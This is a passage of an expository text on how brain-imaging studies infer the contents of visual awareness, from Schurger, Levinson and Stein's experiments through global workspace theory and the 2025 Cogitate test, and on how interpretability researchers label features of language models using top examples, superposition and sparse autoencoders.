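Schurger found no difference in norm (vector length) between visible and invisible drawings in either set of voxels. His conclusion depends on this null result, because a stronger signal would make the direction steadier. If noise pushes a vector sideways by 1 unit, the vector turns by about 11 degrees if its length is 5, but only about 6 degrees if its length is 10. Schurger argues that a difference in signal-to-noise ratio can't adequately explain the steadier direction, since neither the average norm nor its variance differed.

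Twelve people are too few to show that two averages are equal. Let *d* be the average difference in norm between the two conditions, and *s* the standard deviation of that difference across people. For a standard paired test, the 95% confidence interval is

*d* ± 2.2 *s*/√12, or about *d* ± 0.64 *s*

If *s* were 10% of the typical norm and *d* were zero, the true difference could still be more than 6% in either direction. An effect half as large as *s* would reach significance only about a third of the time. Schurger's rank-based test would have similar sensitivity. The result makes a large, consistent difference in norm unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

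The norm may also be a poor measure of how strongly the brain represented the drawing. Even when people could not see the drawing, they saw a flickering yellowish square, which itself produced a lot of activity. Suppose the square contributes a vector of length 10, and the drawing adds a component at right angles to it, of length 1 when invisible and length 2 when visible. The drawing's contribution then doubles when it becomes visible, but the norm rises by only 1.5%, from √101 (about 10.05) to √104 (about 10.20). Schurger measured the norm in minimally processed data, so the response to the square could have hidden such a difference.

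For the same reason, Schurger's result doesn't directly contradict the stronger responses that Moutoussis and Zeki found with nearly the same method. They compared the size of the response at particular points, whereas he compared the length of a vector across voxels chosen for how well they distinguished faces from houses. Neither experiment settles whether a visible drawing produces a stronger response to its content, but Schurger's does show that something besides the strength of activity may differ when a person becomes aware of a stimulus.

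### Content in areas that become less active

The *default-mode network* is a group of brain areas that usually become less active when a person starts a task involving the outside world. An activation map would show its response to a picture as a decrease, which researchers often take to mean that the network has no part in seeing the picture. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues (2021) looked in this network for information about what the picture showed.

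Researchers adjusted the contrast of pictures of faces, animals, houses and manufactured objects until each of 25 people recognised about half of them. The same picture at the same contrast could therefore be recognised on one trial and missed on another. On each trial, people chose one of the four categories, guessing if necessary, and said whether they had seen an object. They chose the right category 79% of the time when they recognised the object and 32% of the time when they didn't. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

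Levinson and colleagues found that recognised and unrecognised pictures produced responses in almost the same parts of the brain, but recognition made both increases and decreases in activity larger. They then tested whether a classifier could identify a picture's category from the activity in each area.

| Area | Change in average response with recognition | Category decodable on recognised trials |
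|---|---|---|
| Frontal and parietal areas active during tasks | Larger increase | Yes, in most |
| Default-mode network | Deeper decrease | Yes, in most |
| Brainstem, thalamus and basal ganglia | Larger increase | No |
| Category-selective temporal areas | None detected | Yes |

Relying on the strongest activation would wrongly lead a researcher to look for the recognised object in the thalamus before the default-mode network. The thalamus may help a person recognise things without containing any information about what they are. A region's average activity can decrease while its pattern of activity remains distinctive. Similarly, Harrison and Tong decoded a remembered orientation from visual areas whose average activity had returned to baseline.

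The category-selective areas, which include the face area, are the most direct test of the strength hypothesis. Their average activation didn't change detectably with recognition, but the classifier was 14 percentage points more accurate on recognised trials. In early visual cortex, recognition increased average activation but improved the classifier's accuracy by less than 5 points. We should be cautious about the lack of a detectable change in the category-selective areas, because the average includes all four categories, even those to which each area responds weakly. The face area might respond more strongly to faces when they are recognised but hardly change its response to houses, and the average could hide this. A search of the whole brain also found stronger responses to recognised pictures in parts of the same region.

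Levinson and colleagues also used scrambled pictures, which kept some of the simple visual properties of the originals but contained no object. People reported an object in 28% of them, compared with 48% of the real pictures. The researchers found no area where real pictures produced more activity than scrambled ones, as would be expected if stronger responses went with awareness of an object. Scrambled pictures caused more activity in two frontal areas and larger decreases in activity in the default-mode network. The researchers suggest that interpreting an ambiguous picture required more processing in these areas. A larger response in the frontal cortex can therefore accompany a lower chance of seeing an object.

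When pictures went unrecognised, the classifier could not identify their category in any of the areas where activity rose or fell more with recognition. Levinson and colleagues describe this as an all-or-none pattern. In their separate analysis of early visual cortex, however, the classifier identified the category of unrecognised pictures slightly better than chance. Other areas may also contain an activity pattern that is too weak to detect.

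### What counts as invisible

All these experiments depend on deciding which stimuli people didn't see. Researchers either ask people what they saw or test whether they can tell the stimuli apart. A person who says "I saw nothing" may have seen something faint and been reluctant to claim it, so researchers who rely on asking can class partly visible stimuli as invisible.

In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) used both methods on the same 43 people. A face or house appeared for about 17 milliseconds between two masks, patterns that make a brief picture hard to see. On each trial, people chose "face" or "house" and pressed "visible" or "invisible". In half the trials, the contrast of the masks rose by 4 percentage points after each "visible" answer and fell by the same amount after each "invisible"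 one, so people gave the two answers about equally often. Pictures they called invisible in these trials counted as *subjectively invisible*. In other trials, the masks had full contrast to make the pictures *objectively invisible*, meaning people couldn't tell faces from houses.

The measure of performance was *d′*, which separates the ability to tell two stimuli apart from a preference for one answer:

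*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the proportion of faces that a person calls faces, *F* is the proportion of houses that the person calls faces, and *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard Gaussian curve. A *d′* of zero means guessing. The average *d′* for subjectively invisible pictures was 1.20, which corresponds to about 73% correct for someone with no preference for either answer. The average for objectively invisible pictures was 0.02. A Bayes factor of about 4 favoured guessing over better-than-chance performance for the objectively invisible pictures, so Stein and colleagues had some positive evidence of invisibility as well as a failure to find a difference.

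Like Haxby and colleagues, they measured category information by correlating patterns, but they compared the patterns for hidden pictures with those for clearly visible faces and houses from a separate scan. The face and place areas contained a good deal of category information about subjectively invisible pictures, but the evidence for objectively invisible ones was weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.9. The lateral occipital cortex contained category information about both.

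The claim that the face area responds to unseen faces is better supported if "unseen" means that the person denies seeing them. The faces G.K. missed were unseen in this sense. He indicated where he had seen an object, but the researchers didn't ask him to guess whether an object he had missed was a face or a house. The data would also fit a faint experience that he chose not to report. Schurger's participants did have to guess, but their average accuracy was 54% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 49% to 59%.

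A full-contrast mask removes awareness but also weakens the signal that reaches the brain, so the weak evidence in the face and place areas may partly reflect this weaker signal. Stein and colleagues add that they used the same mask for everyone, which may have been stronger than some people needed.

Schurger failed to transfer a classifier between conditions. Stein and colleagues also tested transfer, by comparing invisible pictures with patterns from visible ones, and they succeeded in the lateral occipital cortex. At least some of the pattern for a visible face seems to survive when the face is invisible, as the strength hypothesis requires. The two experiments hid their pictures in different ways and looked at different voxels, but Stein and colleagues had more than three times as many participants, so their positive result is better evidence than Schurger's negative one.

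### Attention and report

Responses to seen and unseen stimuli may differ for reasons other than awareness. The most obvious is attention, which strengthens the response to a stimulus in visual cortex. Extinction appears to be a disorder of attention, so when G.K. saw a face on the left, he had probably also attended to it. The stronger response in his visual cortex could come from attention, awareness or both. Moutoussis and Zeki presented their drawings in random order, so people couldn't attend in advance to the visible ones. But once people noticed a face, they could attend to it in a way they couldn't with a face they hadn't noticed.

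Alertness could have a similar effect. In Levinson and colleagues' experiment, parts of the brainstem that control arousal were more active when people recognised a picture, and the researchers accept that changes in arousal may accompany or even predict recognition. On trials when a person was more alert, they might recognise more pictures and show larger responses across the brain, without the larger responses causing the recognition.

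To report seeing a face, a person also has to decide that it was a face, remember this and prepare an answer, while someone who sees nothing has less to remember. Frontal and parietal activity that seems to reflect awareness might come from these later steps. Rees (2007), in *Neural correlates of the contents of visual awareness in humans*, concluded that awareness appears to require parietal and frontal activity as well as a representation in visual areas. That view fits theories in which content has to spread widely through the brain to become conscious.

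Researchers have since run *no-report* experiments, in which people see the stimuli but don't make any judgement about them. Cohen (2024) notes that in many such experiments, frontal and parietal activation disappears, along with the P3b, a late electrical response that some researchers had taken as a sign of consciousness. These findings make it risky to treat strong frontal activity as a sign of awareness. They can't show that the frontal cortex is irrelevant, since a pattern of activity may remain when the average response disappears. To look for better signs of consciousness, Cohen and his colleagues combined the no-report method with stimuli of graded strength.

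Levinson and colleagues asked for a report on every trial, so their frontal results may reflect preparation of the report rather than recognition. If the classifier had been detecting people's upcoming answers, it should also have detected them on unrecognised trials, but a control analysis found that it didn't. This is some evidence against the objection, but guessing "house" after seeing nothing may not involve the same activity as remembering a house and naming it.

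For patients who can't speak or move, brain activity may be the only available sign of awareness. Block describes a woman who met the criteria for a vegetative state. Her premotor cortex became active when Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis, and her parahippocampal place area became active when they asked her to imagine walking through her house. A critic suggested that her brain might just have been responding to the word "tennis". Owen replied that the activity had lasted for 30 seconds, until he asked her to stop. His argument relies on her having followed an instruction, and a strong response to a word would not have shown that she had.

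## Whether awareness comes in degrees

Most of the awareness experiments described so far sort trials into "seen" and "unseen". This may be misleading if awareness near the limit of visibility comes in degrees. Suppose a person's brain contains a face pattern of strength 6 and a house pattern of strength 4. If awareness is all-or-none, the person may see only the face, and an observer who identifies the stronger pattern knows what the person is experiencing. If awareness comes in degrees, the person may see a clear face and a faint house, and an observer who identifies only the stronger pattern misses the house.

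The disagreement over degrees of awareness is about whether there is anything between failing to see a dim lamp and seeing it. Intensity is a separate matter, since a dim lamp looks different from a bright one even when both are plainly visible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, accept that conscious contents vary in intensity but hold that their presence is all-or-none.

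### From competition to ignition

The best-known all-or-none account is *global workspace theory*. In 1988, Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without awareness, and that a content becomes conscious when it becomes available to all of them. In the version that Dehaene and Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, neurons with long axons connect the processors. These neurons occur throughout the brain but are most common in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex.

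The process starts when stimuli activate specialised areas and produce rival patterns of activity, which suppress each other as the humps did in Liu and Wang's model. An invented example shows how this can turn a small difference into an all-or-none result. Let two patterns have activations *a* and *b*, which can't go below 0 or above 10, and suppose that they change at each step as follows:

new *a* = *a* + (*a* − *b*)/2

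new *b* = *b* − (*a* − *b*)/2

The gap between *a* and *b* doubles at each step. If they start at 5.2 and 4.8, the gap grows from 0.4 to 6.4 in four steps, and at the fifth step *a* reaches 10 and *b* falls to 0. If they start at 6 and 4, they reach those values in three steps. The final activations are the same in both cases, so they show which pattern won but not how far ahead it was at the start.

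Other parts of the brain can influence which representation wins. *Consciousness* (Maia and Cleeremans, 2005) reviews models of this *top-down bias*. One simulates a task in which people watch a stream of letters and press the left button for an X that follows an A, and the right button for anything else. In the model, an X activates both responses. But if the previous letter was an A, a prefrontal unit that has stayed active since then strengthens the left response, so it wins.

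In the arithmetic example, adding 0.6 to a pattern that starts at 4.8 would raise it to 5.4, so it would end up stronger than a pattern at 5.2 that the stimulus had activated more. This bias may not be enough, however, when a person is attending to one thing and something else is striking, because the striking stimulus may still produce the strongest activation.

According to Dehaene and Naccache, a pattern that crosses the threshold triggers *ignition* about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus. Activity suddenly becomes self-sustaining, spreads widely, and grows in the areas that first processed the stimulus. The rest of the brain can then use the content for speech, reasoning and planning. A stimulus that doesn't reach the threshold produces a local response that quickly fades.

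Maia and Cleeremans also think the winner of a brain-wide competition determines what a person experiences. They call the winner a *coalition*, a group of neurons in many areas that excite one another. But they doubt that the brain has sealed-off processors, because its areas are heavily interconnected. They suggest instead that the whole network settles into the interpretation that best fits its input and the knowledge stored in its connections. On their account, processing is graded even though the result tends to be all-or-none.

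### Strongest or most influential

A coalition could win by being the most active or by having the most influence on the rest of the brain. Maia and Cleeremans explain why the two usually go together. Neurons that fire strongly and steadily are more likely to join the winning coalition, and neurons in that coalition then excite one another further. So when researchers find more activity for a seen face than for an unseen one, as they did with G.K., the extra activity may have caused the face to win or resulted from its winning.

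Stimulation experiments give some evidence that the strength of activation causally affects awareness. When Benjamin Libet and his colleagues stimulated the sensory cortex of patients in the 1960s, the patients felt something only if the current was strong enough and lasted long enough. Maia and Cleeremans conclude that strong, sustained firing may be necessary for awareness, but not that it is sufficient.

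In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defines winning by influence and compares consciousness to fame. In his view, a content becomes conscious by gaining "clout", or control over what the brain does next, and doesn't have to move to a special place in the brain. He endorses Nancy Kanwisher's point that activation strength doesn't indicate consciousness until we know what the brain does with it. deCharms and Zador's imagined neuron, which has no axon, could fire as fast as any other but would have no clout.

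Dennett illustrates the idea with a novelist who is about to appear on a magazine cover and a popular television show when an earthquake takes over the news. The novelist has everything that normally makes a person famous but does not become famous. In the same way, a pattern of activity that could have influenced the rest of the brain, but didn't, was not conscious. Consciousness then depends partly on what happens after the activity begins, so no measurement of activation at a single moment could show that the activity is conscious.

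Defining winning by influence can make the theory circular. Suppose a researcher says that a person was aware of a face because the face pattern had the most influence, and measures influence by whether the person could report the face. The explanation then only repeats the observation. Dennett avoids this by arguing that consciousness consists of a content's influence, rather than being caused by it, just as fame consists of its usual effects.

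That is a claim about what consciousness is, and it doesn't explain why some contents gain influence and others don't. Activation strength could be part of the explanation, if researchers measure it separately from influence. They could record how strongly neurons fire, then alter the firing and see what changes in other brain areas, in memory or in later choices. If stronger firing then turned out to have more influence, that would be a discovery, and it would be a further one if influence correlated with reports of awareness.

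Ned Block, who disagrees with Dennett about what consciousness is, suggested in 2005 that a losing coalition, such as looping activity between the motion area MT and the primary visual cortex, might be enough for an experience that the person can't report. Maia and Cleeremans reply that we don't normally experience stray lines and movements alongside whatever we are looking at. In binocular rivalry, people usually report one picture or the other rather than a mixture. Maia and Cleeremans concede that people might have such experiences without being able to report them, but see no reason to assume so. Their reply makes Block's suggestion less attractive, but reports can't rule it out, just as they couldn't show what G.K. experienced.

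### Strength, stability and distinctiveness

In *Consciousness*, Cleeremans (2008) set out a graded theory in which a representation's availability to consciousness depends on its *quality*, which has three parts. *Strength* is the number of units involved and how active they are. *Stability* is how long the pattern lasts. *Distinctiveness* is how little the pattern overlaps with the patterns for similar things.

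A pattern can be strong without being distinctive. Suppose two units respond to one face with activations of (10, 9) and to another with (9, 10). These vectors are only 6 degrees apart, so a little noise would make the faces hard to distinguish. Responses of (3, 0) and (0, 3) would be much weaker but 90 degrees apart. An observer who measured only total activation would rank the first pair higher, although the second pair might give the rest of the brain a clearer signal.

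In this theory, even weak patterns continuously influence processing, so several patterns of different quality can affect behaviour at once. A strong pattern can determine a response alone, but a weak one can do so only in combination with other signals, as when a barely glimpsed word makes a related word easier to recognise.

The strongest patterns aren't the most available to experience. After enough practice, the patterns that control a skill such as walking can become so strong that they guide behaviour without supervision. A person can attend to them, for instance after stumbling, but usually doesn't. Cleeremans therefore treats availability to experience as the sum of *potency* (the power to influence behaviour) and availability to control. These invented scores illustrate the result.

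| Pattern | Potency | Availability to control | Availability to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strong but still controllable | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Automatic | 10 | 2 | 12 |

An observer who picked the most potent pattern would choose the automatic one, even though the person is more aware of something else. Cleeremans drew the curves for these relationships to illustrate the theory and did not fit them to data, so the peak in the middle is a hypothesis.

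The theory also risks being circular, as Dennett's does. Strength, as defined above, can be measured without knowing its effects. But Cleeremans writes that high-quality representations are "by definition" more potent, which would make the link between quality and influence true whatever an experiment found.

On this theory, awareness requires both a high-quality representation and a brain that has learned to represent its own representations, so that the person can know about them. People with *blindsight* can respond to objects that they say they can't see. Cleeremans takes this as a sign that a high-quality representation can stay unconscious when it is disconnected from other parts of the brain.

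### What people report near the threshold

When two targets appear in quick succession, people often miss the second, an effect known as the *attentional blink*. Maia and Cleeremans describe a workspace model of it by Dehaene and his colleagues. In this model, the first target creates a pattern that briefly sustains itself and inhibits the second target's pattern at the two highest of four processing stages. The second target therefore gets through the early stages but not the later ones.

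Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked people to rate on a continuous scale how visible the second target, a word, had been. The ratings clustered at the two ends. During the attentional blink, people tended to see the word either about as well as at other times or not at all. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, describe this pattern as part of workspace theory's strongest evidence that access to consciousness is not gradual.

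The clusters matter because averages can't show whether awareness is graded or all-or-none. The average rating is 50 whether people rate half the words at 0 and half at 100 or rate every word at 50. Similarly, a brain response that grows smoothly with contrast when averaged over trials might come from an all-or-none response that occurs more often at higher contrast.

Other researchers have found more gradual reports of awareness. Ramsøy and Overgaard (2004), in *Introspection and Subliminal Perception*, asked people to describe their experiences of briefly shown figures and used the answers to develop the four-point *Perceptual Awareness Scale*: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. People used the middle points as well as the ends, and they tended to judge the figures more accurately when they gave higher ratings. This suggests that people who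 reported a glimpse had seen something and were not just guessing.

How people divide up the scale can change the result, though. Suppose the clarity of an experience varies from trial to trial in a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. One person moves to the next rating at 35, 50 and 65, and another at 48, 50 and 52.

| | No experience | Brief glimpse | Almost clear | Clear |
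|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spaced boundaries | 16% | 34% | 34% | 16% |
| Closely spaced boundaries | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

The experiences are equally graded in both cases, but the second person's answers look all-or-none. Ratings can also mislead in the opposite way, looking gradual when awareness of each part of a picture is all-or-none. If a picture has four parts and a person has an even chance of seeing each one, the person will see exactly two parts on 38% of trials and all or none of them on only 13%. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige mention an intermediate view of this kind, on which access to consciousness is partial and hierarchical.

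Researchers also disagree about whether the lowest rating, "no experience", reliably picks out unconscious processing, according to a public review of *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’*. The same doubt applies to the pictures people called invisible in Stein and colleagues' experiment. The response presents simulations and EEG recordings to show that changes in people's criteria can distort neural measures of consciousness.

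Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for two clusters in brain activity rather than in ratings. Dehaene and Naccache cite 2021 work by Sergent and colleagues, in which a stimulus at the threshold could produce either of two distinct brain responses. The same group found this split when people made no report, so preparing an answer can't explain it. This is better evidence for an all-or-none step in the brain than ratings are, but it doesn't show that experience changes in one step. A graded experience could depend on earlier activity, and the step could mark when the person becomes able to use it.

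Bert Windey and Axel Cleeremans suggested that whether awareness comes in degrees depends on the *level of processing*. Awareness of simple properties such as colour would come in degrees, while awareness of meaning would be closer to all-or-none. In a 2013 experiment with Wim Gevers, they briefly showed people coloured digits. Some people judged the colour, and others judged whether the number was larger or smaller than five. As display time increased, visibility rose more gradually for those judging colour than for those judging number.

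Their proposal could explain why Sergent and Dehaene found clusters with words while Ramsøy and Overgaard found intermediate ratings with simple figures. But those two experiments also used different scales and different ways of making the stimuli hard to see. The experiment with digits is better evidence because it kept the stimuli the same and changed only the judgement. Still, a judgement about colour can be partly right in a way that "larger than five" can't, so the task may have affected how people judged visibility rather than what they saw.

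### Graded responses from a network with thresholds

A network with thresholds can still produce graded behaviour, as Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, showed with simulations of hearing and vision. An auditory unit and a visual unit inhibited each other and sent signals to an audiovisual unit, which sent feedback to both. The output of each unit was

output = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.75(*q* − *φ*))]

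where *q* is the unit's internal state and *φ* is the value at which the output is half its maximum. The output rises from 10% to 90% of its maximum as *q* increases by about 5.9, so a unit by itself isn't an on-off switch. Feedback makes the response of the whole network more abrupt.

Noel and colleagues counted a combined flash and beep as fully perceived if the audiovisual unit's output peaked above 0.8 and the outputs of both other units peaked above 0.2. If only one of those two passed 0.2, they counted the stimulus as partly perceived. They calculated each trial's reaction time by multiplying the area under the audiovisual unit's activation curve by 10 milliseconds and subtracting the result from 300 milliseconds. Over 625 settings of the network with 100 trials each, reaction times averaged 193 milliseconds for fully perceived stimuli, 229 for partly perceived ones and 283 for unperceived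 ones. The average for partly perceived stimuli was 9 milliseconds below the midpoint of the other two averages.

The simulation shows that thresholds and gradual behaviour are compatible. Fixed thresholds decided what counted as perceived, but the area under a curve can take any value, so the method could still produce intermediate reaction times. The simulation doesn't show that the network had graded awareness, and Noel and colleagues say that none of their models has any experience.

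They then tested 29 people for about ten hours each. In trials with a cue, a faint flash, a faint beep or both occurred near one hand before one of the index fingers was vibrated. The cue was on the same side as the vibration in 80% of these trials. People pressed a button as quickly as possible to show which finger had vibrated, then said whether they had noticed a flash, a beep, both or neither.

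Noel and colleagues measured the cue's effect by dividing the reaction time after a correct cue by the reaction time after a misleading one, so a ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect. For combined cues, the median ratio was 0.86 when people noticed both parts, 0.91 when they noticed one and 0.96 when they noticed neither. If people took 500 milliseconds to react after a misleading cue, these ratios would correspond to 430, 455 and 480 milliseconds after a correct one.

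Noel and colleagues interpret the middle value as a sign of graded experience. But it could also arise if people were either fully aware or unaware of the flash, and likewise of the beep. The ratio was 0.857 when people noticed a flash alone and 0.925 when they noticed a beep alone. The 0.91 for partly noticed cues lies between these values, as we would expect if people responded to the flash on some trials and the beep on others. A direct test for degrees of awareness would require people to rate the clarity of a single flash.

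The ratio for unnoticed cues was 0.96, reliably below 1, so a cue can change what a person does without the person reporting it. If influence makes a content conscious, as Dennett's account holds, it must be wide or lasting enough to count as fame, and a defender of the account has to specify how much is enough.

### What the 2025 test found

In April 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of global workspace theory and a rival, *integrated information theory* (The New York Times, 2025). The rival theory identifies experience with the way a system's parts causally affect one another, and locates human experience mainly towards the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance which results would count for or against each.

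In the test, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. The researchers used functional MRI, electrodes inside the skull, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, a different group took part for each method.

In Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige's summary of the results, classifiers could identify the category of a picture, such as a face or an object, from prefrontal activity whether or not the category mattered for the task. They could not identify the particular face or object, and they could identify its orientation only with MEG. Prefrontal areas responded strongly when a picture appeared. The agreed workspace prediction also required a second ignition when the picture disappeared, but none occurred. Areas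 at the back and side of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not continuously carry its orientation. Activity within the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised, although integrated information theory required it to.

People presumably saw which face was on the screen, yet the classifiers could decode from prefrontal activity only that it was a face. If a single winning pattern in the prefrontal cortex fixed everything a person experienced, the classifiers should have decoded more. The result is less of a problem if the winning coalition includes the visual areas, which could hold the details while the prefrontal cortex carries something more abstract. As in Riggall and Postle's memory experiment, the classifiers may also have missed finer patterns.

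*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a preprint reply from supporters of workspace theory, points out that ignition did occur 200 to 800 milliseconds after pictures appeared, however long they lasted and whether or not they mattered for the task. It adds that everyone could see the pictures clearly, so the test could not compare conscious with unconscious processing. The lack of a response when pictures disappeared is still evidence against the prediction that the theory's supporters had accepted. But the reply is right about the test's limits, which also apply to the question of degrees because clearly visible pictures can't show what happens between seeing something and missing it.

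The next tests may not answer that question either. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare the two theories in non-human primates and mice, which can't report how clear an experience was.

In a commentary on a language model, Dehaene and Naccache describe a more direct experiment that would work equally well with people. Researchers would show an image at many levels of contrast and check whether early responses rise steadily while activity in the workspace switches on suddenly. They would then present two images at once, such as a face and a house. If the workspace has room for only one, the house should be shut out when the face enters, but if awareness comes in degrees, a weaker trace of the house should remain available alongside the face.

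## Labelling network features by the inputs that activate them most

The fusiform face area is named for the pictures that activate it most, and researchers name parts of artificial networks in much the same way. They run a trained network on many texts or images and record one unit's activation for each input. They then look at the ten or twenty inputs that activated the unit most and name it after what those inputs have in common.

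The researcher compares one unit's responses to many inputs and takes the input that produces the strongest response as the guide to what the unit represents. This differs from the scanner case, where the observer compared the responses of several areas to one picture.

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each unit has a separate activation at each token. A top example is therefore usually one token shown with the text around it. A large model has too many units for people to label, so another language model often reads the examples and writes the labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the units, or neurons, of an older model, GPT-2. They tested each label by having a model use it to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on other text.

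### One neuron with several labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a convincing label may depend on the texts a researcher uses. They recorded the activations of neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, on sentences from four collections. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

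To find out how common such patterns were, two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The researchers also collected the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in BERT's activation space. Both people found a pattern in 82% of these sets of sentences. A random direction presumably has no special role in the network, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role.

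Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors and so form clusters. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, so they share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections.

Pooling the collections would not fully solve the problem. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations in each of two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, one collection would have supplied the entire pooled top ten. Some directions had a more consistent meaning, since certain words became steadily more or less common along them in more than one collection.

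### Superposition

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things within a single collection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

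One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It could give Korean text the direction (1, 0), citations (0, 1) and dialogue (0.71, 0.71). If only one feature is present at a time, the two activations together show which one it is. But the first neuron responds to both Korean text and dialogue. If each feature can reach a strength of 10, Korean text can raise this neuron's activation to 10, but dialogue can raise it only to 7.1. The top examples could all be Korean, and a researcher who read only those would not learn that the neuron also responds to dialogue.

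The arrangement becomes ambiguous when features occur together. Korean text and citations, each of strength 7.1, together produce the vector (7.1, 7.1), which is also the vector for dialogue of strength 10. Superposition therefore works best when features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. It also works better with more neurons, because a larger space has room for many directions nearly at right angles. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.04, so a feature of strength 10 would change the reading along another feature's direction by only about 0.4.

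Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that is either on or off. The network reads four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other kinds. Its average *loss*, the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of text.

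### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers have to find the directions before labelling them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of activation vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic.

The first part of an SAE, the *encoder*, calculates the activation of each feature *i* from the model's activation vector *x*:

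*f*ᵢ(*x*) = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is a list of weights and *b*ᵢ is a constant. A negative result becomes zero, so the feature is either inactive or positive. The second part, the *decoder*, uses these activations to rebuild the vector:

*x̂* = *c* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *c* is a constant vector. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise the average of

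‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty on activation, which pushes most features to zero, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because the SAE could otherwise have a low penalty just by using tiny activations and very long directions.

Suppose the model's vector is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the vector perfectly with activations of 3 and 4 for the first two features, at a penalty of 7*λ*. It can also do so with the third feature alone, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 5*λ*, so training favours this second solution.

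A feature's activation is how much of that feature's direction the sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds when it reconstructs the model's activation vector. This amount need not match how much of a concept the text contains, or how certain the model is that the concept is present.

Bricken and colleagues mainly studied an SAE with 4,096 features, trained on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active at any one token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activation vectors, so up to 35% lay outside the features that researchers could label. In the largest SAE, about 65% of features were *dead*, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens and so had no top examples from which to make a label.

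### Measuring the fit at every activation level

Researchers have to label the features that an SAE finds, and they often start with the inputs that activate each feature most. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until someone looks at their weaker activations. The usual test of a label can also miss what the weaker activations show. Bills and colleagues tested labels on a mixture of top examples and random text. Most random text doesn't activate a sparse feature, so a label can score well by separating very strong activations from zero.

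Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to a feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. A member of the team then scored how interpretable the examples were, without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. However, the features' labels fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

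One feature responded to Arabic script, so its label was easy to check from the characters in the text. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature. When the feature was barely active, 25% of the tokens were Arabic, and when its activation was above 5, 98% were. Arabic was therefore about 190 times as common among the weakest activations as in the training data, but inferring Arabic from such a weak activation would still be wrong three times out of four.

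The opposite error is to miss Arabic text because the feature is inactive. In one random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". A second Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The first feature's label correctly described what activated it, but a researcher who used that feature alone to detect Arabic would have missed these tokens.

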